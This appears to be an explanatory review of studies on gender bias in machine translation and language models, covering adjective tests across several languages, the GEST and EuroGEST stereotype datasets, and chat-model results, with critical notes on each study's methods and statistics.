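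| English into Italian, November 2019 | Feminine | Masculine | Same form for both | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 37.3% | 39.2% | 20.7% | 2.8% |
| DeepL | 22.8% | 45.6% | 26.5% | 5.1% |
| Bing Microsoft Translator | 1.5% | 58.8% | 33.1% | 6.5% |

Google's figures are nearly even because it had begun to show both masculine and feminine forms for single words in late 2018, and the researchers counted both. For Bing and DeepL, they counted only the first translation. A single word is also a weak test of which gender a system assigns to a person. Italian dictionaries list adjectives in the masculine, so *gioioso* for "joyful" may be the dictionary form rather than a reference to a man.

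Rescigno and colleagues did not label the adjectives as flattering or unflattering, but they named the few that Bing translated as feminine. In Italian these were "devious" and "joyful". In Spanish they were "artistic", "bossy", "calm", "diplomatic", "dynamic", "extrovert", "humorous", "industrious" and "placid". Only "devious" and "bossy" are plainly unflattering. This doesn't match the Icelandic result for character, but eleven words are too few to refute it.

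The same study also has a better test of an appearance word. The researchers chose 30 Italian nouns like *pianista*, which have the same form for men and women, and translated sentences such as "I am a pianist". They then added "beautiful", "efficient", "intelligent", "sad" or "famous" before the noun. Bing translated "I am a famous pianist" into Italian with the masculine *Sono un famoso pianista*, and "I am a beautiful pianist" with the feminine *Sono una bellissima pianista*. The table gives the share of feminine translations with "beautiful" and with the other four adjectives.

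| System | Italian | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 43% / 3% | 80% / 3% | 80% / 3% |
| DeepL | 83% / 53% | 73% / 13% | 97% / 7% |
| Bing Microsoft Translator | 63% / 13% | 43% / 3% | 67% / 7% |

"Beautiful" raised the feminine share by at least 30 points in every case. The effect can't come from flattery in general, because "intelligent" and "famous" are also flattering, and the feminine share for their group was mostly tiny. This agrees with the Icelandic finding that good looks are associated with the feminine, and extends it to two more companies' systems and three more languages. The rest of the pattern remains untested, because the researchers did not try "ugly" or "handsome" and pooled "sad", their only negative word, with three positive ones.

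Google's system offered both genders for single adjectives and was the most balanced of the three. This fix did not extend to full sentences, where it had the strongest preference for the masculine.

### Icelandic adjectives when the gender is known

In *The GenderQueer Test Suite* (2024), Friðriksdóttir returned to Icelandic adjectives and their valence with a different kind of test. Each short English text first states who the people are. In one, the speaker is a woman with male friends, and the text describes the whole group as 25 years old and the friends as tall. The system must give every adjective the right gender, which is neuter for the mixed group and masculine for the friends. Like WinoMT, the test has correct answers, so Friðriksdóttir could score accuracy.

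She included 306 adjectives. The correct form was feminine for 71, masculine for 71 and neuter for 164, with roughly equal numbers of positive, negative and neutral words for each gender. She reasoned that a system is probably biased if it gets a gender right mainly when the adjective has a certain valence. If it linked bad traits with women, for example, it should translate "the women are dumb" correctly more often than "the women are smart".

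The test covered seventeen systems, all entered in the 2024 edition of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Accuracy on the adjectives ranged from 0.3% to 88.9%, and the LLM Claude 3.5 scored highest. Many of the systems did worst on feminine forms. Most of the feminine adjectives they got right were positive, while most of the correct masculine ones were negative or neutral. Sólmundsdóttir and colleagues had found the reverse for words about character.

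The masculine half of this result is weak evidence, because 47 of the 71 adjectives that should have been masculine were negative or neutral. A system that ignored valence would also get mostly negative and neutral ones right. The feminine half is more informative, since only 24 of the 71 feminine adjectives were positive. But Friðriksdóttir gives no significance test for it, and her analysis does not separate looks from character. A few flattering words for looks among the feminine adjectives would be enough to make the result fit the crossed pattern.

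Accuracy and free choice are also different measures. A system may use the feminine form of "weak" when the text doesn't indicate gender and still use the masculine form correctly when the text says the person is a man. Both studies could therefore be right about their own systems, which were three or four years apart.

### Tests of current systems

The Icelandic study separated words about looks from words about character and labelled each word for valence. No later study appears to have repeated this design on a current translation system or LLM, though several from 2025 and 2026 are similar in some respects.

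The study closest in form is *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT* (Oprea, 2025), which compared the two systems on 175 sentences, some describing people with adjectives, and five target languages. Both systems tended to choose the masculine when the gender was unclear. ChatGPT offered alternatives more often, but its main translations followed much the same distribution as Google's. Oprea compared systems, languages and types of sentence, but not flattering and unflattering words, so the study confirms the masculine default without testing the crossed pattern. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for labelling gender in translations, includes a test of two LLM-based systems from English into Italian, in which people of unspecified gender also became men far more often than women.

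*Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs* (Xu and Mendes, 2026) tested Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on translation into European Portuguese. All four favoured the masculine, and the dedicated translation systems, Google Translate and DeepL, did so more than the two LLMs. The 120 test sentences came from WinoMT, so the results are about jobs and are not evidence for or against a claim about adjectives.

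*Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (Mohammadi, Tamborini and colleagues, 2025) tests single words from an older list of word pairs. It compares each English word's position in a word embedding, a numerical map of meanings, with the positions of "he" and "she", then compares the Italian translation's position with those of *lui* and *lei*. The list mixes jobs, objects and qualities without separating positive words from negative ones. The measure can also give surprising results, such as placing "architect" much closer to "she" than to "he" in English.

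Other recent work puts adjectives in front of job titles, so the job as well as the adjective can influence the gender in the translation. *Gender Bias in English-to-Greek Machine Translation* (Gkovedarou, Daems and De Bruyne, 2025) does this for Greek, and *GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) does it for several languages. The Greek study also describes a practical obstacle to repeating the Icelandic test. DeepL offers two versions of some short Greek sentences but not others, and Google Translate offers two versions for certain languages but not for Greek. A tester who typed in "I am strong" today might get one answer or two, depending on the system and the language, and would have to decide whether to treat two answers as neutral or count only the first.

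*EuroGEST* (2025) provides the closest check on the individual associations, although it did not test translation. It measured stereotypes in multilingual language models across the official languages of the European Union. The associations of women with beauty and men with strength were among the most consistent, but in most languages the models were neutral on the idea that women are weak or leaned the other way. As in the Icelandic counts, the flattering associations, strong men and beautiful women, were firmer than the unflattering ones.

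## Genderless languages translated into English pronouns

Researchers can also run the test in the other direction, from a language that doesn't mark gender into English. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "He was timid" and "She was timid", which both become *Hän oli arka* in Finnish. Apart from any general preference for "he", a system translating the Finnish into English can only base its choice of pronoun on the word for "timid".

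Translations into English are easier to score because only the pronoun shows gender. A program just has to look for "he" or "she", and testers don't have to drop adjectives that have a single form for every gender, as they did in Icelandic. They can also compare source languages directly, because they look for the same two pronouns in each case. However, some translations use "it", "they" or "the person" instead, or have no pronoun at all.

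In 2017, Quartz's *Google Translate’s gender bias pairs “he” with “hardworking” and “she” with lazy* arranged a set of such translations from Turkish as a poem. Hard-working people were "he" and lazy people were "she", but optimists were "she" and pessimists were "he". Strong and weak people were both "he". A beautiful person was "she", but a very beautiful person was "he". A test needs many adjectives because results this inconsistent would let a writer choose examples to support almost any theory.

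### Common adjectives in a dozen languages

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, mainly studied job titles, but they also tested 21 adjectives to see whether the bias extended beyond occupations. They hand-picked these from the thousand most frequent adjectives in a large collection of American English texts, choosing ones that could describe a person. They then used Google Translate to produce English translations of short sentences containing the adjectives, such as *ő [adjective]* in Hungarian. The twelve source languages were Malay, Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian, Armenian, Bengali, Japanese, Turkish, Yoruba, Basque, Swahili and Chinese.

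The published percentages for adjectives are all multiples of one eleventh, so each result is apparently based on eleven translations. The table shows some of these percentages as counts. Where a row adds up to less than eleven, the program found no pronoun in the remaining translations.

| Adjective | "She" | "He" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Shy | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Mature | 4 | 4 | 1 |
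| Smart | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Dumb | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Strong | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Brave | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Cruel | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Desirable | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Guilty | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Across all 21 adjectives, about 49% of the translations were masculine, 15% feminine and 19% neutral. "Happy" and "shy" were the only words with more feminine than masculine translations, and "mature" was tied.

The results show a clear masculine default but no clear differences between adjectives. "Smart" and "dumb" had nearly the same results, and "brave" and "cruel" had identical ones. "Cruel" could help to separate valence from stereotype, and its translations were mostly masculine, but so were those of most adjectives on the list. A change in one language would move any of these results by nine percentage points. Even the gap between "shy" and "strong" would occur by chance about three times in ten, by Fisher's exact test.

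Prates and colleagues also discuss words that are missing from their table. They write that "kind" and "ashamed" were mostly feminine, "arrogant" was mostly masculine, and "attractive" was feminine and neutral equally often. Of all these words, only "attractive" plainly describes looks. They also conclude that "desirable" leaned feminine, although their table has four masculine translations and one feminine.

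### Praise and blame in Korean

A larger test from Korean shows the effect of valence better. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*, took 124 positive and 200 negative descriptions from a Korean sentiment dictionary. They removed words about appearance, such as "pretty" and "tall", to keep prejudice out of the categories, so their results are mainly about character and behaviour.

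| Share of feminine translations | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Naver Papago | 7.9% | 3.5% |
| Kakao | 1.6% | 1.8% |

The researchers had suspected that negative words would attract feminine pronouns, as negative words for character did in the Icelandic study, but Google and Papago did the opposite. The difference may come from the words each study tested. The positive examples in the Korean paper are "kind" and "good in manner", and a negative one is about speaking rudely, whereas many of the positive Icelandic words were about strength and cleverness. If systems associate warmth with women and agency with men, praise for kindness would attract feminine pronouns and praise for cleverness would attract masculine ones.

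Each description appeared in four versions, which varied the politeness of the sentence and the formality of the pronoun. Google never produced a feminine translation of the formal versions, which used *ku salam* ("that person"). In the informal versions, the rates of feminine translation work out to about 47% for positive descriptions and 27% for negative ones. A test that used only the formal pronoun would have found a masculine default and no stereotyping.

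Cho and colleagues summarized each set of sentences in a single score:

*P* = √(*p*_w × *p*_m + *p*_n)

Here *p*_w, *p*_m and *p*_n are the shares of feminine, masculine and neutral translations. *P* is 1 if every translation is neutral, 0.5 if half are "he" and half "she", and 0 if all have the same gender. The score doesn't depend on which sentences get which pronoun, so a system that called every kind person "she" and every rude person "he" could score 0.5, the same as one that chose at random. The researchers warn that a higher share of feminine pronouns may reflect a social stereotype rather than a weaker masculine default.

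### Adjectives from Turkish students

The researchers in the studies so far chose which adjectives to test, but Ciora, Iren and Alikhani (2021), in *Examining Covert Gender Bias*, took theirs from an earlier study that had asked Turkish undergraduates to describe men and women. After removing inherently gendered words, they had 97. They called a word masculine- or feminine-coded if more than 60% of its uses were for that gender, and neutral otherwise. *Agresif* ("aggressive") was masculine-coded and *güçsüz* ("weak") feminine-coded. The labels therefore come from speakers of the source language, although students may not be typical of the country.

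In April 2021 the researchers put each adjective into the sentence *O [adjective]*, meaning "he/she is [adjective]", and translated it with four commercial systems. Only 6.7% of the pronouns were feminine. SYSTRAN used "she" for 24.5% of the adjectives and Microsoft for 3.1%, while Google and Amazon each used it for 2%, or about two adjectives.

Of the sentences with "she", 83% contained a feminine-coded adjective. The systems used "she" significantly more often with feminine-coded adjectives than with masculine-coded or neutral ones. But SYSTRAN produced at least three-quarters of the sentences with "she", so this is mostly a finding about SYSTRAN. The other systems used "she" too rarely to show much of a pattern.

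Of the sentences with "he", 47% contained a masculine-coded adjective. The systems used "he" for nearly the whole list, and the reported figures imply that about 44% of the list was masculine-coded, so the share would be close to 44% even if stereotypes of men influenced the translations.

The second template was *O [adjective] birisidir*, "he/she is someone who is [adjective]", which is a normal thing to say in Turkish. The researchers wanted to know whether mentioning a person would make the translation more masculine, because the linguist Friederike Braun had found that Turkish speakers tend to interpret neutral words such as *insan* ("human") as referring to men. With this template, 74% of the feminine sentences became masculine, and 2.8% of the masculine ones became feminine. Roughly 20 sentences changed to "he" and 10 to "she"; the percentages differ so much because far fewer sentences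 were feminine to begin with.

The extra word for a person may not be the cause, since other additions had a similar effect. When Ciora and colleagues added adjectives to Turkish sentences about jobs, "good" changed 15% of the feminine pronouns to masculine and "very bad" changed 38%. For example, adding "very bad" changed the pronoun for an intensive care nurse from "she" to "he". Farkas and Németh had found that "good" and "bad" seldom changed the pronoun in translations from Hungarian. The two results are compatible, because the Turkish job titles so rarely produced "she" that even 38% of those cases is about 1% of all sentences. Feminine translations seem to depend on a close match with a familiar phrase, and almost any addition can change the pronoun back to the masculine default.

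Ciora and colleagues did not report results for appearance and personality separately, so their test can't show whether the crossed pattern found in Icelandic also exists in Turkish.

### Gender words added in Turkish

Translation from English into Turkish can also reveal a bias, although Turkish doesn't require a choice of gender. The usual word for both "brother" and "sister" is *kardeş* ("sibling"). A translator can keep the gender by adding a word, as in *erkek kardeş* ("male sibling") or *kız kardeş* ("female sibling"). All three are acceptable, so a single translation rarely looks wrong. A system shows bias when it adds the word for one gender more often than for the other, which is called asymmetrical gender marking.

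Ciora and colleagues combined four pairs of English words, such as "brother" and "sister", with 30 stereotyped jobs, descriptions and activities, half associated with men and half with women. They used the same four systems to translate the resulting 120 sentences about men and 120 about women, such as "My sister is an engineer".

The systems left out the gender in 47.7% of the sentences about men and 25% of those about women. All the omissions for women came from one word, *yeğen*, which means both "niece" and "nephew" and to which the systems never added a gender word. Excluding *yeğen*, the systems left out the gender in about 30% of the sentences about men and none of those about women.

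The systems left out men's gender more often when a sentence paired them with something stereotypically masculine (52% of sentences) than with something stereotypically feminine (43%). For example, the Turkish translation of "The young men are soccer players" omitted the gender, but the translation of "The young men are secretaries" kept it. The same comparison is impossible for women because, apart from *yeğen*, the systems always marked them as women.

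The researchers interpret this as treating men as the norm and women as the exception. The translations about women are better in one respect, because they keep information from the English that the translations about men lose. But a reader who sees *kardeş* for brothers and *kız kardeş* for sisters may assume that a sibling described only as *kardeş* is male. The test covers only four pairs of words, one of which showed no difference, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which words the researchers chose.

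### A man and a woman in the same sentence

A tester can also name a man and a woman and then use a pronoun that could refer to either. In Turkish, *Sally ve Adam rakip. O daha hızlı koşuyor* means that Sally and Adam are rivals and one of them runs faster. Google Translate and GPT-4 both translated the second sentence as "He runs faster". Because the pronoun could refer to Sally, "he" can't simply be a convention for an unknown person.

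*Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) contains 3,950 scenarios of this kind in Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. GPT-4 drafted most of them, and people wrote 514. In 1,593 scenarios, a stereotype might influence the choice of pronoun. Another 790 are neutral, such as one about buying a hat, and the other 1,567 contain enough information to work out who is meant.

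In the scenarios open to stereotyping, Google used "he" 75% of the time and "she" 19%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 used "he" 60% of the time and "she" 22%. NLLB-600M, a small open model, used "he" 47% of the time and "she" 46%. The next table shows how many times "he" appeared for each "she". The last row is calculated from the published pronoun shares.

| Content of the sentence | Google Translate | GPT-4 |
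|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Traditionally masculine traits and interests | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Professional success | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Physical ability | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Feminine-associated traits | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Neutral content | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Zahraei and Emami emphasize that the ratio is two to three times higher for masculine content than for feminine content. Compared with neutral sentences, such as those about buying a hat, sentences about leadership or sports cars were more likely to get "he", but feminine-associated sentences about kindness, baking or painting were no more likely to get "she". However, the feminine category mixes traits with hobbies, and none of the categories covers looks, which produced some of the clearest feminine results in other tests.

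Even when the context makes the right pronoun clear, a stereotype can lead to the wrong one. In one scenario, an uncle is an astronaut, an aunt is a chef, and one of them often prepares food in zero gravity, which must be the uncle. Google and GPT-4 both chose "she", apparently because of the cooking. GPT-4 was right in 89% of the scenarios with a definite answer, while Google was right in 55% and used "he" in 85%.

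The accuracy scores for the other two types are less useful. Zahraei and Emami accept only "one" as correct, as in "One is helpful and kind", because "they" could refer to both people. Few English speakers would write that, and GPT-4 scored close to zero even though it used "they" in 13% of the stereotype scenarios. When the researchers trained an open translation model, mBART-50, on part of their data, it used neutral pronouns in 93% of such cases in the test set. It had learned their convention, but its scores on ordinary translation were slightly worse.

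### Systems that display both genders

In December 2018, Google acknowledged that its translations had tended to be masculine for words like "strong" and feminine for words like "beautiful". It began to show both a masculine and a feminine translation for sentences translated from Turkish into English, and *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) announced the same for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. Anyone who repeats the 2018 test on Google's website may therefore get two translations where Prates and colleagues got one. Ciora and colleagues tested Google after this change and mention the feature, but they don't explain how they counted a sentence with two translations.

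In *Gender Bias and Contextual Sensitivity in Machine Translation*, Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal (2024) compared translations of 1,734 Turkish sentences about emotions from film subtitles. None of the sentences had a subject pronoun, which Turkish lets speakers omit. Google gave more than one gender or avoided the pronoun in 72% of its translations, compared with 28% for Gemini, 23% for DeepL and 3% for ChatGPT.

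They then calculated the proportions of "he" and "she" in the remaining translations. For Google, these are only the sentences its feature missed, which may differ from the rest in length or wording. Its masculine rate therefore cannot be compared with ChatGPT's, which covers nearly the whole set, or with Google's rate from before 2018.

ChatGPT used "he" almost every time for anger, pride and fear, and used "she" more often for sadness, shame and joy. Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal say this exactly matches gender stereotypes, but research they cite associates fear with women. When they supplied the surrounding sentences, which made the gender clear, ChatGPT chose correctly 98% of the time and Google 52.5%. Displaying both genders had thus done little to help Google use the clues in a longer text.

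Newer models have been tested less in this way. The Basque study by Murillo and colleagues included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but it tested job titles and did not cover translation into English pronouns.

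## Sentence tests of sixteen gender stereotypes

People often describe their character without using a trait adjective, as in "I couldn't handle my feelings" or "I would never let myself be manipulated." A test built on a list of adjectives would miss such sentences. GEST is a dataset of 3,565 of them, covering sixteen stereotypes about women and men. In translations into nine Slavic languages, sentences about beauty were the most feminine and those about leadership and professionalism the most masculine. The order was much the same in later tests in 30 languages, but the measured strength of the stereotyping depends heavily on the task.

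### How GEST was built

For *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders*, Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues (2023) first interviewed five gender experts from universities and non-governmental organisations. A team member trained in sociology then grouped more than 100 stereotypes from the research literature into sixteen, which the experts checked. Seven are about women and nine about men. Each has several parts, so "Women are weak", for instance, includes being delicate, vulnerable and unable to defend oneself.

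Five professional translators, four women and one man, each wrote about 50 sentences for every stereotype. Each sentence had to leave the speaker's gender open in English but require a choice of gender in Slovak, and that choice had to reflect the stereotype. "I am emotional" qualifies because a man would say *Som emotívny* in Slovak and a woman *Som emotívna*. Many Slavic languages also mark the speaker's gender on past-tense verbs, so "I cried" also qualifies.

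The translators produced 4,002 sentences, and a member of the research team checked each one in two steps. The checker first rated how stereotypically male or female the sentence was without knowing which stereotype it was meant to illustrate, then saw the stereotype and rated how well the sentence represented it. If the checker disagreed with the translator at either step, a second person made the final decision. The team removed 323 sentences this way and another 114 because they weren't in the first person singular.

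This is more careful than the method behind the Icelandic adjective list, which researchers wrote and labelled themselves. But only ten people, all under 40, wrote and checked the GEST sentences, and Pikuliak and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences reflect how the writers perceive the stereotypes.

### Looks, character and social role

Pikuliak and colleagues don't sort the sixteen stereotypes any further, but their example sentences suggest this division:

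| Subject | Women are … | Men are … |
|---|---|---|
| Looks | beautiful | |
| Strength | weak | strong |
| Character and habits | emotional and irrational; gentle, kind and submissive; empathetic and caring; neat and diligent; social | tough and rough; self-confident; rational; childish |
| Social role | | professional; providers; leaders |
| Sexuality | | sexual |

Only one of the GEST stereotypes is mainly about looks, and it is a flattering one about women. GEST has no category for handsome men or for unattractive people of either gender, so it can't test whether systems tend to treat unflattering words for looks as masculine, as they seemed to in Icelandic. At least one of the 243 beauty sentences is about wanting to work as a fashion consultant, not about the speaker's looks, but a sentence about showing off a six-pack comes under "men are strong".

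The social roles overlap with occupations. The examples for "men are professional" include a surgeon and someone who founded a company, and those for "men are leaders" include a manager and a chief executive. If a system makes these sentences masculine, it may be repeating what it does with job titles.

### Two scores for translation

For each stereotype, Pikuliak and colleagues calculate the masculine rate, the share of its sentences that receive a masculine form. They then average the rates for the nine male stereotypes (*p*_m) and for the seven female ones (*p*_f), and combine the two averages into two scores:

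*f*_s = *p*_m − *p*_f

*f*_m = (*p*_m + *p*_f) / 2

The stereotype rate, *f*_s, is 1 if a system makes every male-stereotyped sentence masculine and every female-stereotyped one feminine. It is 0 if the system uses the masculine equally often for both, and −1 if it reverses the stereotypes completely. The global masculine rate, *f*_m, is 1 if the system makes every sentence masculine. Suppose a system uses the masculine for 90% of the male-stereotyped sentences and 60% of the female-stereotyped ones. Its stereotype rate is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and its global masculine rate is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75.

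The two scores separate stereotyping from masculine default, but they aren't independent. From the definitions, *p*_m equals *f*_m + *f*_s/2. Since *p*_m can't be more than 1, it follows that

*f*_s ≤ 2(1 − *f*_m)

At a global masculine rate of 0.75, the stereotype rate can therefore be at most 0.5, which a system reaches if it makes all the male-stereotyped sentences and half of the female-stereotyped ones masculine. The system in the example reached 60% of this maximum. At a global masculine rate of 0.95, the maximum is only 0.1. A system that always chooses the masculine has a *p*_m and a *p*_f of 1, so its stereotype rate is 0, even if the probabilities behind its choices follow the stereotypes.

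This formula gives the ceiling when *f*_m is at least 0.5. Below that, the ceiling is 2*f*_m, because *p*_f can't be less than 0. Pikuliak and colleagues therefore advise comparing systems' stereotype rates only when their global masculine rates are similar.

### What the translations showed

The tests covered Amazon Translate, DeepL, Google Translate and NLLB-200, an open translation model from Meta. Not every system supported all nine languages, which left 32 combinations of system and language. A program identified the speaker's gender in the translations. Native or expert speakers checked a sample and found that the program was right in about 99% of the cases where it assigned a gender. On average, 3,016 of the 3,565 sentences gave a usable result. Most of the others seem to have been translated without gender marking.

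All 32 combinations had a positive stereotype rate, and all but one used the masculine more often than the feminine. The average masculine rate was 86% for male-stereotyped sentences and 70% for female-stereotyped ones, which gives a stereotype rate of 0.16 and a global masculine rate of 0.78. This stereotype rate is well below the 0.44 that a global masculine rate of 0.78 would allow, although Pikuliak and colleagues write that many of the systems were close to the ceiling. The averages imply that about 63% of the feminine translations were of female-stereotyped sentences, so the systems often used the feminine for male-stereotyped sentences too.

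The one exception to the masculine default was Amazon's translation into Russian. The table compares it with Google's translation into Croatian.

| Share of masculine translations | Amazon, Russian | Google, Croatian |
|---|---|---|
| Women are beautiful | 14% | 42% |
| Women are neat and diligent | 36% | 61% |
| Women are empathetic and caring | 28% | 64% |
| Women are weak | 39% | 73% |
| Women are gentle, kind and submissive | 47% | 84% |
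| Men are sexual | 20% | 66% |
| Men are childish | 46% | 80% |
| Men are strong | 63% | 93% |
| Men are professional | 69% | 95% |
| Men are leaders | 73% | 97% |
| *Average of all seven female stereotypes* | 33% | 67% |
| *Average of all nine male stereotypes* | 53% | 88% |

Amazon's system for Russian and Google's for Croatian both have a stereotype rate of about 0.2. The highest possible rate was 0.86 for Amazon's system, given its global masculine rate of 0.43, but only about 0.46 for Google's. Google's rate was therefore nearly half of its maximum, and Amazon's about a quarter.

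To combine the results, Pikuliak and colleagues ranked the sixteen stereotypes from most feminine to most masculine for each system and language. Beauty was the most feminine in 31 of the 32 rankings, and "neat and diligent" was usually next. "Leaders" and "professional" were at the masculine end. Ranks show only the order, so even the most feminine stereotype can have mostly masculine sentences. This happened with several systems, including Amazon's in Ukrainian, where 76% of the beauty sentences came out masculine.

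"Men are sexual" was the only stereotype that the systems associated with the opposite gender. Its sentences are about casual sex, pornography and sudden arousal, and the systems made them feminine about as readily as the sentences for stereotypes about women. Pikuliak and colleagues suggest that sexual descriptions of women are so common in the training text that they outweighed the belief that men want sex more.

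These results help answer a question the Icelandic study left open: whether translation systems link women with unflattering qualities or just with stereotypically female ones. If the systems chose the feminine for unflattering qualities, "weak" would be more feminine than "empathetic" or "neat", and "childish" would be feminine too. But "weak" was more masculine than both "empathetic" and "neat" in both columns of the table, and "childish", which includes sentences about being lazy and forgetting to cook dinner, ranked as a masculine stereotype overall. The systems seem to have followed the stereotype more than how flattering the quality was, although nobody has rated the individual sentences for how flattering they are.

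### Meaning or topic

The systems may also have been responding to particular words rather than to what the sentences mean. To check, Pikuliak and colleagues picked out 166 male-stereotyped sentences that contain words such as "family", "partner" and "kids". A man who provides for his family fits a male stereotype, but people associate families with women. The translation systems made 78% of these sentences masculine, exactly halfway between the averages for male and female stereotypes. In English language models, the family sentences were about as feminine as the female-stereotyped ones.

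Negation causes a similar problem. GEST lists "I did not let my emotions take over" as a sentence about tough men, but it mentions emotions, the subject of a female stereotype. If a system makes this sentence feminine, its stereotype rate falls, even though the system may have linked emotions with women. The rate could therefore understate how strongly a system associates topics with gender. It is also an imperfect measure of stereotypes about character, because a system could score well above 0 by reacting to "make-up" and "company" and ignoring the rest of the sentence.

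### Probability ratios in language models

The same test also works on language models, without translation. Pikuliak and colleagues put each English sentence into a frame such as *"I am emotional", he said* and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she". They tested 11 masked models, which fill in a missing word anywhere in a sentence, and 22 generative models, which predict the next word.

The score for a sentence is the probability of the male word divided by that of the female word. The scores are then averaged within each stereotype, and across the male stereotypes (*q*_m) and the female ones (*q*_f). These are geometric means, so a ratio of 2 and a ratio of ½ average to 1. The stereotype rate for language models is

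*g*_s = *q*_m / *q*_f

Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 30% and "she" 20% after a sentence about leadership, a ratio of 1.5. After a sentence about feelings, it gives them 24% and 20%, a ratio of 1.2. Then *g*_s is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, where a score of 1 means no stereotyping. A general tendency toward "he" that doubled both ratios would leave *g*_s unchanged, so it can't hide stereotyping here as it can in translation.

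Every English model scored above 1. The order of the stereotypes was similar to that in translation, and the scores for individual stereotypes correlated strongly between models, at 0.83 on average. The effect was not large. By the published averages, the ratio of "he" to "she" was about 14% higher for male stereotypes than for female ones in masked models, and about 21% higher in generative models. If "he" and "she" were equally likely after a female-stereotyped sentence, a 21% higher ratio would mean a probability of about 55% for "he" after a male-stereotyped one.

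Larger models tended to score higher, though GPT-2 models scored higher than Pythia models of comparable size. mBERT, trained only on Wikipedia, and Phi-1, trained on text about programming, scored unusually low for their size. Models with instruction training also scored higher than the versions without it, which surprised Pikuliak and colleagues because developers often use such training to make models less harmful. But these were small open models such as Llama 2, which are now old, and the researchers measured probabilities in a fixed frame instead of using the models as chatbots.

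They also tested five multilingual masked models on the Slavic translations by comparing the probabilities of the two forms of a word, such as *emotívny* and *emotívna*. This is the closest of their tests to what happens inside a translation system. Most models scored above 1.2, and generally higher than in English. mBERT was again the exception, and in some languages its associations went slightly against the stereotypes.

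Pikuliak and colleagues then compared the 11 English masked models' GEST scores with their scores on WinoBias, one of the sets of job sentences behind WinoMT. The correlation was 0.95. Models that stereotype jobs more also tend to stereotype character more, which suggests that an occupation test is a better guide to other stereotypes than its narrow subject implies. But eleven models is a small sample, and some of the GEST sentences are also about jobs. None of the models had been corrected for job stereotypes alone, so the correlation may not hold for models that have.

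### The same stereotypes in thirty languages

*EuroGEST* extends the test to 24 multilingual models and 30 languages, including Irish and Turkish. The researchers translated the English sentences by machine, discarded translations that an automatic quality check rated poor, and used word endings to find the sentences that reveal the speaker's gender. They then turned these sentences into pairs that differ only in gender. For example, "I vacuumed the floor" in Polish is *Odkurzyłem podłogę* for a man and *Odkurzyłam podłogę* for a woman.

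About 56,000 of the roughly 71,000 resulting sentences don't reveal the speaker's gender. The researchers added a frame to these, as Pikuliak and colleagues had done in English. For example, the Finnish for "I overreact" appears once with *mies sanoi* ("the man said") and once with *nainen sanoi* ("the woman said"). Professional translators checked 100 sentences per language. They rated translation quality at 90% on average and found 96% of the gender labels correct.

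For each pair, the researchers compared the log-likelihoods that a model gave the masculine version (*ℓ*_m) and the feminine one (*ℓ*_f). A log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sentence. The relative likelihood of the masculine version is its share of the two probabilities:

*r* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*ℓ*_m − *ℓ*_f))

If the masculine version has a log-likelihood of −20 and the feminine one −21, then *r* is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. The formula printed in *EuroGEST* has the opposite sign and would give 0.27, which is the feminine share, though *EuroGEST* labels it the masculine share. This is probably only a printing error, because if the researchers had calculated the scores that way, their finding that models associate beauty with women would be reversed and would contradict nearly every other test.

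The strongest stereotypes across models and languages were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. The stereotype that women are weak did not hold in most languages.

The earlier translation results also showed signs of this. Amazon Translate made sentences about weakness masculine slightly more often than sentences about strength in both Ukrainian (92% against 90%) and Croatian (93% against 91%). The sentences themselves may be part of the reason. In one, the speaker can't lift something heavy, and in another, the speaker has to testify to the police after an assault. A person of either gender might report these situations, and few of the published examples describe a lasting lack of strength.

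Larger models again showed stronger stereotypes. The abstract of *EuroGEST* reports only that instruction-trained models still stereotype, but the researchers add on their conference poster that these models are often more biased than the versions without that training.

*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) criticises EuroGEST for treating grammatical gender as if it were the gender of a person. The two can differ, since a Slovak woman may call herself a *vedec*, the masculine word for a scientist, although the feminine *vedkyňa* exists. The objection is stronger for nouns that refer to things, which the paper studies, than for a sentence like *Odkurzyłam podłogę*, where the verb ending indicates that the speaker is a woman. It doesn't apply to the Finnish pairs, which explicitly name a man or a woman.

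### Chat models

A user would not see any of these likelihoods. A model may assign a slightly higher likelihood to "he said" than to "she said" after a sentence about leadership and still decline to guess when someone asks who the speaker was. In *GenderBench*, Pikuliak (2025) tested this difference by giving the GEST sentences to twelve chat models in two other ways, as part of a larger set of gender bias tests.

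In GenderBench's *Gest* test, the model reads a sentence and picks whether a man or a woman is more likely to have said it. It can avoid the stereotype by picking a third option, such as "neither" or "impossible to tell". The score is the share of stereotypical answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype. Scores ranged from 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.69 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with Claude 3.5 Haiku at 0.58 and GPT-4o at 0.24.

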